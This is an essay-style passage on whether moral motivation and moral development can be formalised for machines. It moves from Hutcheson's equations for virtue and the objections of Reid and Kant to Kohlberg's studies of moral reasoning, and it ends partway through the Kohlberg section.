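# Can moral motivation and moral development in machines be formalised?

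## What formalising a moral motive would mean

Moral motivation is whatever moves an agent to do what it judges right, because it is right. To formalise it is to state it as rules, measured quantities or a procedure that someone can follow without further judgement. Philosophers have tried to put moral motivation into mathematics since 1725, and others have argued since 1748 that this cannot be done. The question now also concerns engineers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build systems that take moral considerations into account when they act. A machine might predict people's moral verdicts, contain a model of a moral motive, or have such a motive itself, and people often mistake one of these for another.

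Suppose three people each find a wallet in the street and return it. Anna has noticed a security camera and fears that the police will trace her. Ben has handed in lost things since childhood and does so without thinking. Clara returns the wallet because it belongs to someone else and she owes it to him. All three do the same thing, and the difference in their motives shows only when circumstances change. Anna would keep the wallet if there were no camera. Ben may hand in even a wallet that someone has clearly thrown away. Clara acts on what she thinks she owes, so she would no longer feel bound to return the wallet if she learned that the owner had thrown it away.

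When Clara concludes that keeping the wallet would be wrong, she makes a moral judgement, and Anna may well make the same one. The guilt Clara would feel if she kept it is a moral feeling, an emotion tied to moral judgement. Moral development is change over time in how an agent judges, feels and acts morally, as when a child who returned things for fear of a scolding grows up to return them for Clara's reason. If Anna noticed that she was honest only in front of cameras and set out to change, that would be self-development, which is moral development that an agent pursues as her own aim.

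*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which research assistants handed 17,303 wallets to employees at banks, museums, post offices, hotels and public offices in 40 countries. The researchers counted how many employees emailed the supposed owner within 100 days. Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those that held the local equivalent of $13.45. In the three countries where some wallets held $94.15, employees reported 72% of those wallets.

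The researchers then tried to separate the motives. Fear of punishment did not explain the pattern, since onlookers, security cameras and differences in lost-property law made no meaningful difference to it. Concern for the owner explained part of it, since employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with a key in it, which is useful to the owner and worthless to anyone else. For the rest, Cohn and colleagues pointed to a reluctance to see oneself as a thief. They asked survey respondents to rate from 0 to 10 how much failing to return the wallet would feel like stealing, and the ratings rose with the amount of money inside. Clara's motive is slightly different, because she thinks about what the owner has a claim to, while someone averse to theft may think mainly about their self-image. No condition in the experiment separates these two motives.

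### Four tasks under one name

Formalising a motive like Clara's can mean any of four things:

- giving rules for the verdict, such as "return a lost thing if you can find its owner";
- measuring how strong the motive is;
- modelling the motive as a function that takes in the circumstances and predicts what the person will do;
- building a system that has the motive.

Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the next. The rule about lost things fits Anna, Ben and Clara equally well, but it does not show how strongly any of them feels bound by it. Predicting what a person will do from the strength of a motive also requires knowing how that motive trades off against everything else that moves them. Cohn and colleagues built a four-part model that can be simplified to an inequality: an employee reports the wallet when A + T > M + E, where A is concern for the owner, T the aversion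 to seeing oneself as a thief, M the value of the money and E the effort of writing to the owner. More money raises both T and M. The survey ratings suggest that T rises, but only the employees' behaviour shows that it tends to rise more than M.

Predicting honest behaviour does not require a motive to be honest. A spreadsheet could use the inequality to forecast return rates without having any aversion to theft. People who presumably do have the motive are poor at modelling it. The researchers asked 279 leading academic economists and 299 members of the public for predictions, and only 29% of the economists and 18% of the public expected reporting to rise with the money in the wallet.

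### What a number for a motive can mean

The kind of scale used determines how much one can do with a rating of guilt or duty. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) defined measurement broadly as assigning numerals to things according to rules. He classified scales by which changes to the numbers preserve the information they carry.

An ordinal scale gives only an order. The hardness scale for minerals ranks them, but the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 2 to 3. An interval scale, such as Celsius, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, so 20 °C is not twice as warm as 10 °C. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68 and 50. On a ratio scale, such as length, zero means none of the quantity, so two metres is twice one metre.

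Stevens thought that most of the scales psychologists widely used were ordinal. Strictly, one should not average such scores, though he allowed that doing so often led to fruitful results. The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who choose their methods by these types ignore long-standing criticisms. The distinction is still useful when summing motives, because their scores may be only ordinal and so, strictly, should not be added.

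Suppose a questionnaire rates guilt and compassion from 0 to 10. Dora scores 5 and 5, for a total of 10, and Emil scores 9 and 2, for a total of 11, so Emil appears to have the stronger moral feelings. But if the scale is only ordinal, we can replace every score with its square root, because this keeps the ratings in the same order. Dora's total is then 4.47 and Emil's is 4.41. The ranking has reversed, so the ratings never supported it. The inequality for the wallets compares a feeling with money, so it requires a common unit for the two as well as equal steps on the scale. Stevens recalled a British committee that spent seven years on whether sensation can be measured. One member held that a law relating sensation to stimulus is meaningless until somebody explains what it means to add one sensation to another. Anyone who proposes to add guilt and compassion needs to explain what that addition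 means too.

### What moves people to act

Building a system that has a moral motive requires some view of what a motive is, and philosophers disagree about that. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a chapter of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone. We use reason to discover how ideas are related and what causes what. A merchant may add up his accounts correctly, but the total matters to him only because he wants to pay his debts and go to market. Hume therefore called reason the "slave of the passions", because it directs an impulse that comes from elsewhere. Later in the work, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, he argued that moral rules cannot be conclusions of reason, since morality moves people and reason by itself does not. He wrote, "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to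 conform the will to it." Hume also thought that some desires, benevolence among them, are so calm that people mistake them for reason, which would explain why Clara might say she felt no passion at all.

Faraci and McPherson (2017), in *Ethical Judgment and Motivation*, explain the modern Humean view with a story from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a shop with a list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. If the man's list doesn't match his trolley, he changes what is in the trolley, but if the detective's list doesn't match it, she changes her list. Desires work like the shopper's list and beliefs like the detective's. Anti-Humeans reply that a moral belief can move a person by itself, or can produce the desire that does. They point out that someone who has resisted temptation will usually explain that the act was right, without mentioning a desire.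 Humeans answer that people's accounts of their own motives are unreliable.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a moral judgement motivates by itself. Internalists hold that a sincere moral judgement necessarily motivates at least a little. Externalists hold that it motivates only with the help of a separate desire. In an example from the philosopher Michael Smith, which Faraci and McPherson retell, you persuade a friend that he should give to famine relief, and then a collector knocks at the door. You expect your friend to give, and if he doesn't, you look for a special explanation, such as a change of mind or weakness of will. Internalists take this expectation as a sign that motivation is part of the judgement itself.

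Externalists point to the amoralist, who sincerely judges that an act is right but does not care. Internalists usually reply that such a person uses moral words in inverted commas, like a criminal who, hoping for a shorter sentence, tells the court he knows he did "wrong". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives a case that this reply does not fit. A woman works for the sick and poor for twenty years, concludes that she has done enough and loses all motivation to go on, yet still judges that she ought to. She is not obviously insincere, depressed or confused about what "ought" means. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral psychology, empirical work in* (2012) adds brain-injured patients who reason normally about morals but seem unmoved. In response to cases like these, many internalists have retreated to the weaker claim that moral judgement is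 linked to motivation only in people who are rational or psychologically normal, or only across a community as a whole.

Externalists have to explain why motivation follows judgement so reliably in most people, and a desire to do whatever is right would explain it. Smith objects that a good person cares about her friend's welfare directly, and that caring only about rightness as such is a kind of fetish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Sigrún Svavarsdóttir replies that a desire to be moral can lead a person to care directly about others, and that this concern can later become independent of that desire.

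Smith (2023), in *The Refined Moral Problem*, restates three claims from his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*. Each is plausible, and together they look inconsistent:

1. The judgement that an act is right expresses a belief about an objective matter of fact.
2. Someone who judges an act right is, other things being equal, motivated to do it.
3. Motivation takes both a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and desires and beliefs are distinct, so that neither guarantees the other.

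The first two claims imply that a certain kind of belief brings motivation with it, which the third appears to rule out. A. J. Ayer rejected the first claim and took moral judgements to express attitudes, a position known as non-cognitivism. Philippa Foot, an externalist, rejected the second, and John McDowell, an anti-Humean, rejected the third. Smith keeps all three. In his analysis, to judge an act right is to believe that everyone would want it done if they were fully rational. Someone who holds that belief but lacks the desire is irrational, so belief and desire are distinct but connected by rationality. It is a further question whether fully rational agents would converge on the same desires, and Smith concedes that if they would not, all talk of obligation rests on a false presupposition. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) also withdraws his earlier account of how one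 can criticise a desire that someone has for its own sake.

Philosophers developed these positions for people, but one can also apply them to a machine that only outputs correct verdicts. The machine prints "return it" or "keep it" when asked about any wallet and is always right, but nothing else in it depends on the answer.

To an externalist, this machine could be an amoralist. Its judgements may be genuine, if it has beliefs at all, but engineers would have to supply the motive separately, as a goal. If they gave it the single goal of doing whatever is right, Smith's complaint about fetishism would apply to their design. A non-cognitivist would deny that the machine makes moral judgements, however good its record, because it lacks the attitudes that such judgements express. Internalists who allow no exceptions must also deny it. Faraci and McPherson imagine a man raised without ethical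 concepts who joins a society that has them and learns to use "ought" like everyone else, but never feels moved to do what he says he ought to do. They suggest that it is tempting to hear inverted commas in everything he says, and the verdict machine is in much the same position. Internalists who look for the link between judgement and motivation in the community could be more willing to say that the machine judges, since it uses a language whose human speakers are normally moved by "ought".

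On Smith's own view, a machine that truly believed the act right but had no desire to do it would be irrational. McDowell and other anti-Humeans would suspect that it gives the right answers without seeing the situation as a virtuous person does. On their view, a machine that did see it that way would need no added goal. None of these philosophers could accept correct verdicts as proof of a moral motive. Engineers would have to look for a desire on some of these views and a better grasp of the situation on others.

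### Moor's kinds of ethical agent

In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, the philosopher James Moor (2007) sorted machines by how ethics enters into what they do. Many are only ethical impact agents, whose actions have good or bad effects, like a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, like a cash machine that pays out the right amount or a device that warns pilots when they fly too near the ground. Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information about many situations and resolve conflicts between principles. Full ethical agents can do this too, and also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity for mental states that are about something). Normal adult humans are the standard example. The scheme is still in use, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses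 its value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

A locker that opens only to the owner's code is an implicit ethical agent. A lost-property program that weighs the owner's privacy against the need to search the wallet for an address would be an explicit one, and Clara is a full one. Moor describes explicit agents as acting from ethics, not merely according to it, but this requires less than Clara's motive. An explicit agent derives its action from principles that it represents. This does not explain why it acts on the result, and its designers may just have programmed it to carry out whatever action it derives.

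Moor does write of such a robot's desire to perform the right action. He borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who proposed that one can treat a complex system as if it had beliefs and desires when this is the best way to predict its behaviour. Moor notes that one can adopt this "intentional stance" purely as a tool, without thinking that a computer desires anything in the way people do. The robot's desire is then part of a model used to predict its behaviour, which leaves open whether the robot has a moral motive.

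Moor did not think that machine ethics had to wait for an answer. Some people argue that only full ethical agents are ethical agents, and others that no machine can become a full one, but he held that neither argument rules out the field. He answered the objection that a robot without consciousness cannot really do ethics by replying that a chess program plays chess without consciousness. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, a popular version of the argument from 2009, he asked why robots could not be built to resist temptation and so be more like angels than people are. The comparison with chess works well for decisions but less well for motives, because a chess move is equally good whatever the player's reason for making it, whereas Clara and Anna differed only in their reasons.

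Moor's proposed test has the same limit. He suggested judging a robot's ethical competence by comparing its decisions with human ones or, better, by asking it to justify them. In 2007 he considered explicit ethical robots futuristic, but today's language models (neural networks trained to predict text and then to act as assistants) can justify a moral decision on request. A persuasive justification is evidence that the system can judge well, which is all Moor wanted from it. It is weaker evidence of motive, because Anna could justify returning the wallet in the same words as Clara.

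## Equations for virtue and their first critics, 1725–1797

The Irish philosopher Francis Hutcheson proposed to calculate people's motives from their actions. In the subtitle of his *Inquiry* (1725), he promised "a Mathematical Calculation in Subjects of Morality" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Francis Hutcheson*). The Earl of Shaftesbury, whose moral philosophy Hutcheson was defending, had already written in 1711 of a "moral arithmetick" that adds and subtracts the parts of a person's happiness. Hutcheson's equations were his own, but Jaffro (2013), in *La mesure du bien*, agrees with earlier historians that he found the idea in Shaftesbury.

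### Six axioms

Hutcheson believed that people have a moral sense, which makes them approve of benevolence (the desire for other people's good) as immediately as the ear takes pleasure in harmony. Approval comes in degrees, and he wanted a rule for them. *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* uses five letters: M is the public good a person produces, B their benevolence, A their abilities, S their self-love and I their "interest", meaning the private good at stake for them.

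Hutcheson holds that the good people do (M) depends on their benevolence (B) and their ability (A), so M = B × A. Likewise, the private good they secure for themselves (I) depends on their self-love (S) and their ability, so I = S × A. If two people have equal abilities and act in like circumstances, the one who does more good is more benevolent. If they are equally benevolent, the abler one does more good. Hutcheson cared most about the first equation rearranged as B = M/A, which counts a person as more benevolent the more good they do and the less ability they had to do it.

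The sixth axiom deals with mixed motives. When self-love and benevolence both favour an act, they add together, so M = (B + S) × A. Since S × A is I, M = BA + I and therefore B = (M − I)/A. When the act is difficult or disadvantageous to the person, self-love opposes it, so M = (B − S) × A and B = (M + I)/A, where I is now the advantage the person would have had by doing nothing.

Suppose Fay nurses her neighbours through an epidemic, and that this amounts to 12 units of public good from someone with an ability of 2. Her benevolence depends on what she had at stake:

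- if she had nothing to gain or lose, B = 12/2 = 6;
- if she was also moved by the prospect of a legacy worth 4, B = (12 − 4)/2 = 4;
- if she gave up paid work worth 4, B = (12 + 4)/2 = 8.

The neighbours receive the same care in every case, but Fay's benevolence is twice as great when she pays for the care as when she hopes to profit from it.

These numbers are comparisons rather than amounts. Hutcheson wrote that M is in a "compound ratio" of B and A, and Jaffro points out that mathematicians of the time used this term for the product of other ratios. The ratio of 6 to 72, for example, is compounded of 2 to 6 and 3 to 12. On this reading, M = B × A means that the ratio between the good two people do equals the ratio between their benevolence times the ratio between their abilities. Hutcheson therefore wrote M = B × 1 for people of equal ability, since the ratio of two equal abilities is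 1. (The Liberty Fund edition of 2004 misprinted this 1 as the letter I, which wrongly brought self-interest into the equation.) A score of 6 for Fay thus means six times the benevolence of a comparison person whose good and ability both count as 1.

Hutcheson also reasoned that nobody can do more good than they are able to, so virtue is perfect when M = A, and the quotient can never exceed 1. This use of the quotient requires A to be the most good the person could have done, measured in the same unit as M. If Fay could have done 24 units and did 12, her score is 1/2. But someone who does all the good in their power, 12 units out of 12, and gives up 4 units of their own to do it scores (12 + 4)/12, which is above the supposed maximum.

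### What the quotient measures

B stands for a motive, but with the formula it can be calculated only from results. Hutcheson acknowledged that the sixth axiom gives the "external Marks" by which people must judge, because they cannot see into each other's hearts. He wrote that someone who has enough benevolence to overcome any obstacle, but never meets one, is just as virtuous as someone who has struggled. That person has only given other people less proof of it. The same is true of God, to whom nothing is difficult.

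Even the external marks depend on what the agent intended. An advantage that the agent did not intend makes no difference to the morality of the act, and an unforeseen disadvantage adds nothing. An intended advantage counts against benevolence only if the person would otherwise have done less or nothing. Suppose Anna and Clara each return a wallet she has found, in front of a camera, and avoid the same trouble with the police. We must subtract that advantage for Anna, because without it she would have kept the wallet, but not for Clara, who would have returned hers anyway. The calculation is meant to show which of them acted for the owner's sake, but nobody can do it without already knowing that.

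Hutcheson never computed the virtue of an actual person. He admitted that applying mathematics to morals might seem "extravagant and wild" but defended it by pointing to the conclusions it let him draw. One is that moral approval differs from a sense of advantage. We don't like a barren, rocky farm any better when we learn that it yields as much as it can, but we admire a small kindness far more when we learn that it was all the person could do. If approval were only a response to benefits, we would count the benefits and ignore abilities. Hutcheson was most pleased by the conclusion that poverty and bad luck shut nobody out from the most heroic virtue. A statesman who could do 1,000 units of good and does 500 scores 1/2, while an honest trader who could do 10 and does 9 scores 9/10.

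Hutcheson writes a few pages earlier in the *Inquiry* that the best action is the one that "procures the greatest Happiness for the greatest Numbers", a phrase that later became the slogan of utilitarianism. Jaffro argues that the axioms are not an early version of the calculus of pleasures that Jeremy Bentham proposed later in the century. Bentham defined the right act by the happiness it produces, so adding up the happiness determines which act is right. For Hutcheson, virtue is whatever the moral sense approves, which is a kind of motive, so two people can do equal good and still differ in virtue. The happiness that results only helps in comparing one virtuous act or agent with another.

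His account of benevolence also included distinctions that a single letter cannot represent. In the fourth edition he distinguished a calm good will towards all beings that can be happy or miserable, a calm affection for a smaller group such as one's family or country, and particular passions such as pity. He ranked them in that order, from most to least morally beautiful. Yet two people who do equal good with equal ability get the same B, even if one acts from pity and the other from universal good will.

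Hutcheson's equations are weakest when he adapts them to compute vice. He replaces benevolence with hatred, H, and public good with public evil, μ, so that H = μ/A, and again adds or subtracts self-interest. Jonathan Bennett, who put the text into modern English as Hutcheson's *The origin of our ideas of virtue or moral good*, objects that this makes a man who murders a woman he hates less wicked if he also stood to inherit her money. Bennett calls this absurd and suspects that Hutcheson copied the rule mechanically from the one for benevolence. The subtraction makes sense as an estimate of hatred, since someone who kills partly for money may well feel less hatred than someone who kills from hatred alone. It fails as a measure of vice because Hutcheson equates the degree of vice with the degree of hatred, and greed is also a vice.

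The equations remained through the third edition of 1729. In the preface to the fourth, in 1738, Hutcheson said he had left out some mathematical expressions because they "appear'd useless, and were disagreeable to some Readers". But he kept the proportions in words: virtue is still directly proportional to the good produced and inversely proportional to the person's abilities, and the quotient still cannot exceed 1. Objections to treating benevolence as a ratio therefore apply equally to the fourth edition.

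### Reid's objection

The best objection came from Thomas Reid, then a Scottish clergyman and later one of Hume's main philosophical opponents. The Royal Society heard his paper, *An Essay on Quantity*, in November 1748. Its full title describes it as a response to a treatise that applied "Simple and Compound Ratio's" to virtue and merit.

Reid traced the mistake to a bad definition of quantity as whatever is capable of more or less, which had led people to apply mathematics to things that do not admit of it. Pain has degrees, he wrote, "but who can pretend to measure them?" If anyone could, we would have names for amounts of pain as we have for lengths, and patients could tell a doctor how much pain they felt as exactly as they could say when it began. A measure needs a standard, a known degree by which everyone means the same thing, and a way to tell how far another degree exceeds or falls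 short of it, whether by a half, a fifth or a tenth. Doctors now ask patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10, but nobody can infer that a patient who answers 6 is in twice as much pain as one who answers 3.

Reid allowed some quantities to be measured through others. He called length a proper quantity because we measure lines by other lines. Looking only at two moving bodies, we can see that one is faster, but not that it is twice as fast. We therefore measure speed by the distance a body covers in a given time, and Reid called such quantities improper. He set two conditions for giving anything this kind of measure. It must have degrees, and it must be tied to a proper quantity so that the two increase and decrease together, with a definite amount of the proper quantity for each degree.

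On his account, virtue meets only the condition about degrees. He listed beauty, pleasure, wisdom, folly and all the affections among the things that can be greater or less but have no measure, and he doubted that they would ever have one. He thought talk of ratios might please the imagination and illustrate what people already knew, but until someone assigned exact measures to the affections, to calculate virtue from them was "only to ring Changes upon Words". The fifth edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica (1815) repeated the complaint. It described how people pass from speaking of greater and lesser kindness to treating kindness mathematically, and used Hutcheson's ratios as its example.

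Reid's treatment of physics gives Hutcheson a possible reply. Mathematicians had long argued over whether the force of a moving body is proportional to its velocity, as Newton's followers held, or to the square of its velocity, as Leibniz's did. Reid thought the argument was about words. We can know and measure force only by its effects, so each side was free to define it and calculate from that definition. Hutcheson could similarly argue that because nobody sees benevolence directly, he is free to define it as M/A.

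Reid's principles allow two answers. First, distance and time already have units when we use them to define speed, whereas public good and ability have none, so M/A divides one unmeasured thing by another. Second, Reid wanted a definition to agree with the ordinary use of the word, and M/A could give a high score to Anna, whom nobody would call benevolent. One of his arguments against Leibniz also applies to M/A. Leibniz had measured force by the height to which it drives a body upwards. But gravity is weaker at the equator than at Leipzig, so a body thrown up at the same speed rises higher there, and the height depends partly on the place. The good that a kind person does likewise depends on how much need there is nearby. Hutcheson allowed for this with the words "in like Circumstances", but he gave no way to correct for circumstances that differ.

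### What a ratio of benevolence would require

With Stevens's types of scale, we can say exactly how much of the calculation Reid's objection removes. Suppose we can only rank amounts of good. Fay does good rated 12 with an ability of 2 and scores 12/2 = 6. Gil does good rated 20 with an ability of 4 and scores 20/4 = 5, so Fay comes out ahead. Squaring the ratings for good keeps their order, so the squares are just as legitimate. But Fay then scores 144/2 = 72 and Gil scores 400/4 = 100, which puts Gil ahead. Rankings of good and ability therefore don't even settle which of the two is more benevolent.

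For B to be a meaningful ratio, M and A must both be on ratio scales. The sixth axiom also subtracts private good (I) from public good (M), so the two must share a unit, and it adds self-love (S) to benevolence (B). Jaffro notes that only magnitudes of the same kind can be added, and that Hutcheson in effect treats B and S as one kind, strengths of motive, and M and I as another, amounts of good. This makes the algebra coherent but does not supply a unit for either kind.

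Length has a ratio scale because we can lay two rods end to end and compare the result with a third, but we can't combine two people's benevolence in this way. Since the 1960s, measurement theorists have been able to use conjoint measurement instead, which derives scales for two factors from the order of their joint results. To apply it here, we would have to observe the same degree of benevolence at different levels of ability. We might follow one woman before and after she inherits a fortune, assuming that the money does not change her character. Among other tests the results would have to pass, if Fay does more good than Gil when both are poor, she must also do more when both are rich.

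Passing every test would still not show that Fay is twice as benevolent as Gil. Suppose Fay's benevolence is measured as 4 and Gil's as 2. If we square every figure for benevolence and ability, the products stay in the same order, but Fay now has 16 and Gil 4, which makes her four times as benevolent. To choose between "twice" and "four times", we need an independent numerical measure of the good they do, which requires a unit of happiness. Reid had denied that such a unit exists.

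We can still rank people in some cases. If two people have equal abilities and similar opportunities, the one who does more good ranks higher, and so does someone who does equal good with less ability. Fay's scores of 8, 6 and 4 no longer measure amounts, but their order still holds. For the same good and the same ability, giving something up indicates more benevolence than having nothing at stake, which indicates more than needing the prospect of a gain. Reid could accept all this, since he granted that affections have degrees. We lose any general way of comparing people who differ in both good done and ability, such as the statesman and the trader. But Hutcheson's favourite conclusion partly holds, because we need only rank the trader's own options to see that he chose the best act open to him, and a poor man can choose the best of his options as well as a rich one can.

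One could also try to meet Reid's conditions by asking how much money Clara would give up before she kept the wallet. The sum should rise with the strength of her motive, and money is easy to count. Later models that treat moral motives as utilities use this kind of trade-off. The sum measures Clara's honesty relative to her desire for money, but someone who would give up twice as much is not necessarily twice as honest, because that person may simply be richer.

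### Kant's subtraction

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant also treated motives as quantities that can oppose each other. In his *Attempt to Introduce the Concept of Negative Magnitudes into Philosophy* (1763), he argued that a negative magnitude is something real that cancels something else, as a debt cancels savings, and not a mere absence. A contrary motive can cancel part of a good one in this way, so a deed shows only what remains of the good motive. Kant sets out this moral arithmetic before the essay's closing remark. According to Fugate (2016), in *Kant and Leibniz on negative Magnitudes*, that remark takes up less than a tenth of the essay, but commentators have given it nearly all their attention.

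Suppose Hana has 9 degrees of natural greed but overcomes them with 11 degrees of good will, which leaves 2 degrees for helping others. Ivo has only 2 degrees of greed and 6 of good will, which leaves 4. Ivo gives more, although Hana has nearly twice as much good will, so an observer who sees only their gifts will wrongly rank Ivo's good will higher. Kant concluded that we cannot infer with certainty from people's actions how virtuous their dispositions are.

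Hutcheson had allowed for opposing motives by adding I to M, but I stands for the advantage a person gives up, and two people who give up the same sum may differ greatly in how much they wanted it. His equation I = S × A hides this difference because it uses the size of the advantage to measure the strength of the self-love that resists giving it up. Kant's doubt is about that strength, which nobody else can observe. His objection differs from Reid's because he is willing to speak of degrees of greed and good will, and denies only that we can recover them from the remainder.

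### Respect for the law

Kant was still close to Hutcheson in 1762, when he credited him in a prize essay with "excellent observations" on moral feeling. By 1770 he had decided that moral concepts come from the understanding alone. *The Development of Kant's Theory of Moral Feeling* (Zhouhuang, 2017) sets out his reasons. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant argued that feelings differ naturally in infinitely many degrees and so cannot supply "a uniform measure of good and evil". He also thought that strong feelings soon exhaust themselves. The argument about measure concerns verdicts, because your pity being stronger than mine cannot make an act right for you and wrong for me. It does not rule out that each person's pity has a magnitude, and if anything presupposes it.

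Kant denied that feeling decides what is right, so he had to explain what moves people to act on their moral judgements. *Kant on Moral Sensibility and Moral Motivation* (Ware, 2014) quotes a lecture in which Kant said that the understanding can judge, but that grasping how its judgement gains the power to move the will is "the philosopher's stone". Hume had argued that reason never moves anyone by itself. Kant replied that our knowledge of causes is limited to what we can experience, so we can neither understand how a mere thought could produce a feeling nor know that it is impossible.

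The feeling Kant had in mind is respect for the moral law. In the *Groundwork* he wrote that we produce respect ourselves through a concept of reason, whereas most feelings arise because something affects us from outside. Respect resembles fear, because the law binds us whatever we want, and inclination, because we impose the law on ourselves. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) he added that recognising the law must be painful, since it limits our self-love, and also pleasant, since we see that we set the limit ourselves. Respect follows from the judgement that an act is a duty and is not the basis for that judgement. Writers on machine ethics have since used this account to argue that machines lack moral motives.

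Ware raises a difficulty with the account. A driver who wants to speed sees a police officer and slows down. She may feel a pang at having to hold back, but the pang comes after she has decided, so it cannot have made her slow down. If respect is only the discomfort of having one's wishes thwarted by the law, it also comes too late to move anyone. Some interpreters conclude that recognising the law is what motivates the action and the feeling is a by-product. Others treat respect as a force that opposes inclination and overcomes it when stronger, as in the picture of 1763.

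Ware thinks this picture of a battle can mislead. Kant distinguished self-love from self-conceit, an inflated self-regard that treats one's own wishes as law. He wrote that the moral law strikes self-conceit down, and Ware interprets this as disillusionment. A force can enter an equation as a term in a sum, as S does in Hutcheson's, but disillusionment is more like discovering that a banknote is forged. The person stops counting the note rather than weighing it against the genuine ones. If respect works like that, it may still be stronger or weaker, but subtracting greed from it would not describe how the person came to act.

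### Hidden motives and the duty to improve

Kant also narrowed what counts as a moral motive. In the *Groundwork* he describes a shopkeeper who charges every customer the same fair price, but may do so only because it is good for business. Hutcheson would subtract the shopkeeper's self-interest and count the rest as benevolence, while Kant would subtract the benevolence as well. He thought that a naturally sympathetic person who enjoys helping others deserves praise, but that the act has moral worth only if it is done from duty. If someone's motive had a strength of 6, with 4 from sympathy and 2 from duty, Hutcheson would count all 6 towards virtue and Kant only the 2.

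Nobody can observe these figures directly, and for Kant that includes the person who acts. He wrote that experience never lets us establish with complete certainty that someone acted from duty alone, because even after the strictest self-examination, a secret impulse of self-love may have been the real cause. Hutcheson had worried about knowing other people's motives, but on Kant's view Clara cannot be sure of her own, so asking her would not settle whether she returned the wallet because she owed it or because she likes to think of herself as honest.

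Moral motives could still have a magnitude that nobody can measure, just as a sealed box has a weight even if nobody can put it on a scale. Kant's later writings suggest that he thought of virtue in much this way. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he defines it as the strength of a person's maxims, the principles they act on, in fulfilling their duty. He again uses the notation of negative magnitudes, marking virtue as +a, mere moral weakness as 0 and vice as −a. *On the Attempt to Introduce the Concept of Negative Magnitudes* (Genazzano, 2024) argues that Kant had revived the concept between 1790 and 1792. Kant had no unit for this strength, so Reid's objection also applies to +a if it is meant to show more than direction.

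Kant does reject degrees in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), where he holds that a person's basic character is either wholly good or wholly evil. It depends on whether the person puts the moral law above self-love or below it, and an order of priority has no halfway point. Critics object that this implies no moral difference between lying about one's age on a job application and an act of great brutality. Kant could reply that people with the same priorities can differ in how firmly they hold to them and in what they do. Strength would then be a matter of degree, while the priority itself would be a rule that one could state without numbers.

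The *Metaphysics of Morals* also makes moral improvement a duty. Kant names two ends that everyone ought to adopt, their own perfection and the happiness of others. Perfection includes developing one's talents, but its moral part is to make duty itself a sufficient motive. He describes this duty as strict in kind but wide in degree. The goal is clear, but human frailty means that people can only keep making progress towards it. Kant sets no mark like the score of 1 that Hutcheson's trader reaches on any day when he does all the good he can. Someone who handed in a wallet last year from fear of the police, and hands one in this year without thinking of them, may now care about duty, or may only enjoy a reputation for honesty. Kant still held that people must examine themselves and try to improve, although they have no unit for measuring their progress and cannot be certain of the motive they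 are trying to change.

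## Measuring moral development in people, 1932–2010

Kant made moral improvement a duty but offered no way to measure a person's progress. Twentieth-century psychologists mostly studied the reasons people give for their moral judgements, which could be recorded, rather than what actually motivates people. In work published in 1932, the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget told children about a boy who broke 15 cups while trying to help his mother and another who broke one cup while trying to steal cookies. According to *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (Crain, 1985), younger children thought the first boy had done worse because he did more damage. From the age of about 10 or 11, children tended to judge by what each boy was trying to do.

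### Kohlberg's interview

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg suspected that moral thinking goes on developing well beyond that age. For his doctoral thesis of 1958 he interviewed 72 boys aged 10, 13 and 16 from middle- and lower-class families in Chicago. He gave them a series of dilemmas. In the best known, the wife of a man called Heinz is dying of cancer, and a druggist in the town has discovered a drug that might save her. The druggist pays $200 for the radium in it and charges $2,000 for a small dose. Heinz can raise only about $1,000, and the druggist refuses to lower the price or let him pay later, so Heinz breaks into the shop and steals the drug. Kohlberg asked the boys whether Heinz should have done that.

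Kohlberg was not interested in whether a boy answered yes or no. The interviewer asked why, and then whether Heinz had violated the druggist's rights and what sentence a judge should give him. Scorers matched the boy's reasons to one of six stages:

1. **Obedience.** Stealing is bad because you get punished for it.
2. **Exchange.** People may pursue their own interests and should return favours, so Heinz might steal the drug because his wife could do something for him one day.
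3. **Good relationships.** Heinz meant well and loved his wife, while the druggist was greedy.
4. **Social order.** If everyone broke the law whenever they had a good reason, there would be chaos.
5. **Social contract and rights.** Laws are agreements that people can change democratically, but the wife's right to live comes before property.
6. **Universal principles.** A just solution is one that all three people would accept if they did not know which of them they were going to be.

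Kohlberg called the first two stages preconventional, the next two conventional and the last two postconventional. The stages classify justifications, so two people at the same stage can disagree about Heinz. One child defended the theft with stage 1 reasoning, saying that Heinz had asked first, had not stolen anything big and would not get punished. We also cannot infer a person's motives from their stage. Anna, who returned the wallet because of the camera, could give a stage 5 defence of property rights if an interviewer asked.

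### The same boys for twenty years

Kohlberg claimed that everyone goes through the stages in the same order, although many people stop early. Comparing children of different ages cannot establish this, because a 13-year-old at stage 3 may never have been at stage 2. In the first studies to retest the same teenagers, some seemed to have skipped a stage and others had moved backwards. Kohlberg responded by rewriting his scoring manual, which he already thought gave too much weight to the content of an answer and too little to the reasoning behind it.

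Colby, Kohlberg and their co-workers reported the main test in *A longitudinal study of moral judgment* (1983), which followed 58 of the Chicago boys over 20 years, re-interviewing them every three or four years. They used seven of the boys to develop the new manual and tested the order of the stages on the other 51. According to Crain, they found no stage-skipping, and only about 6% of the participants showed signs of going backwards. Four other long-term studies had similar results, although two of them found higher rates of going backwards, up to 15%.

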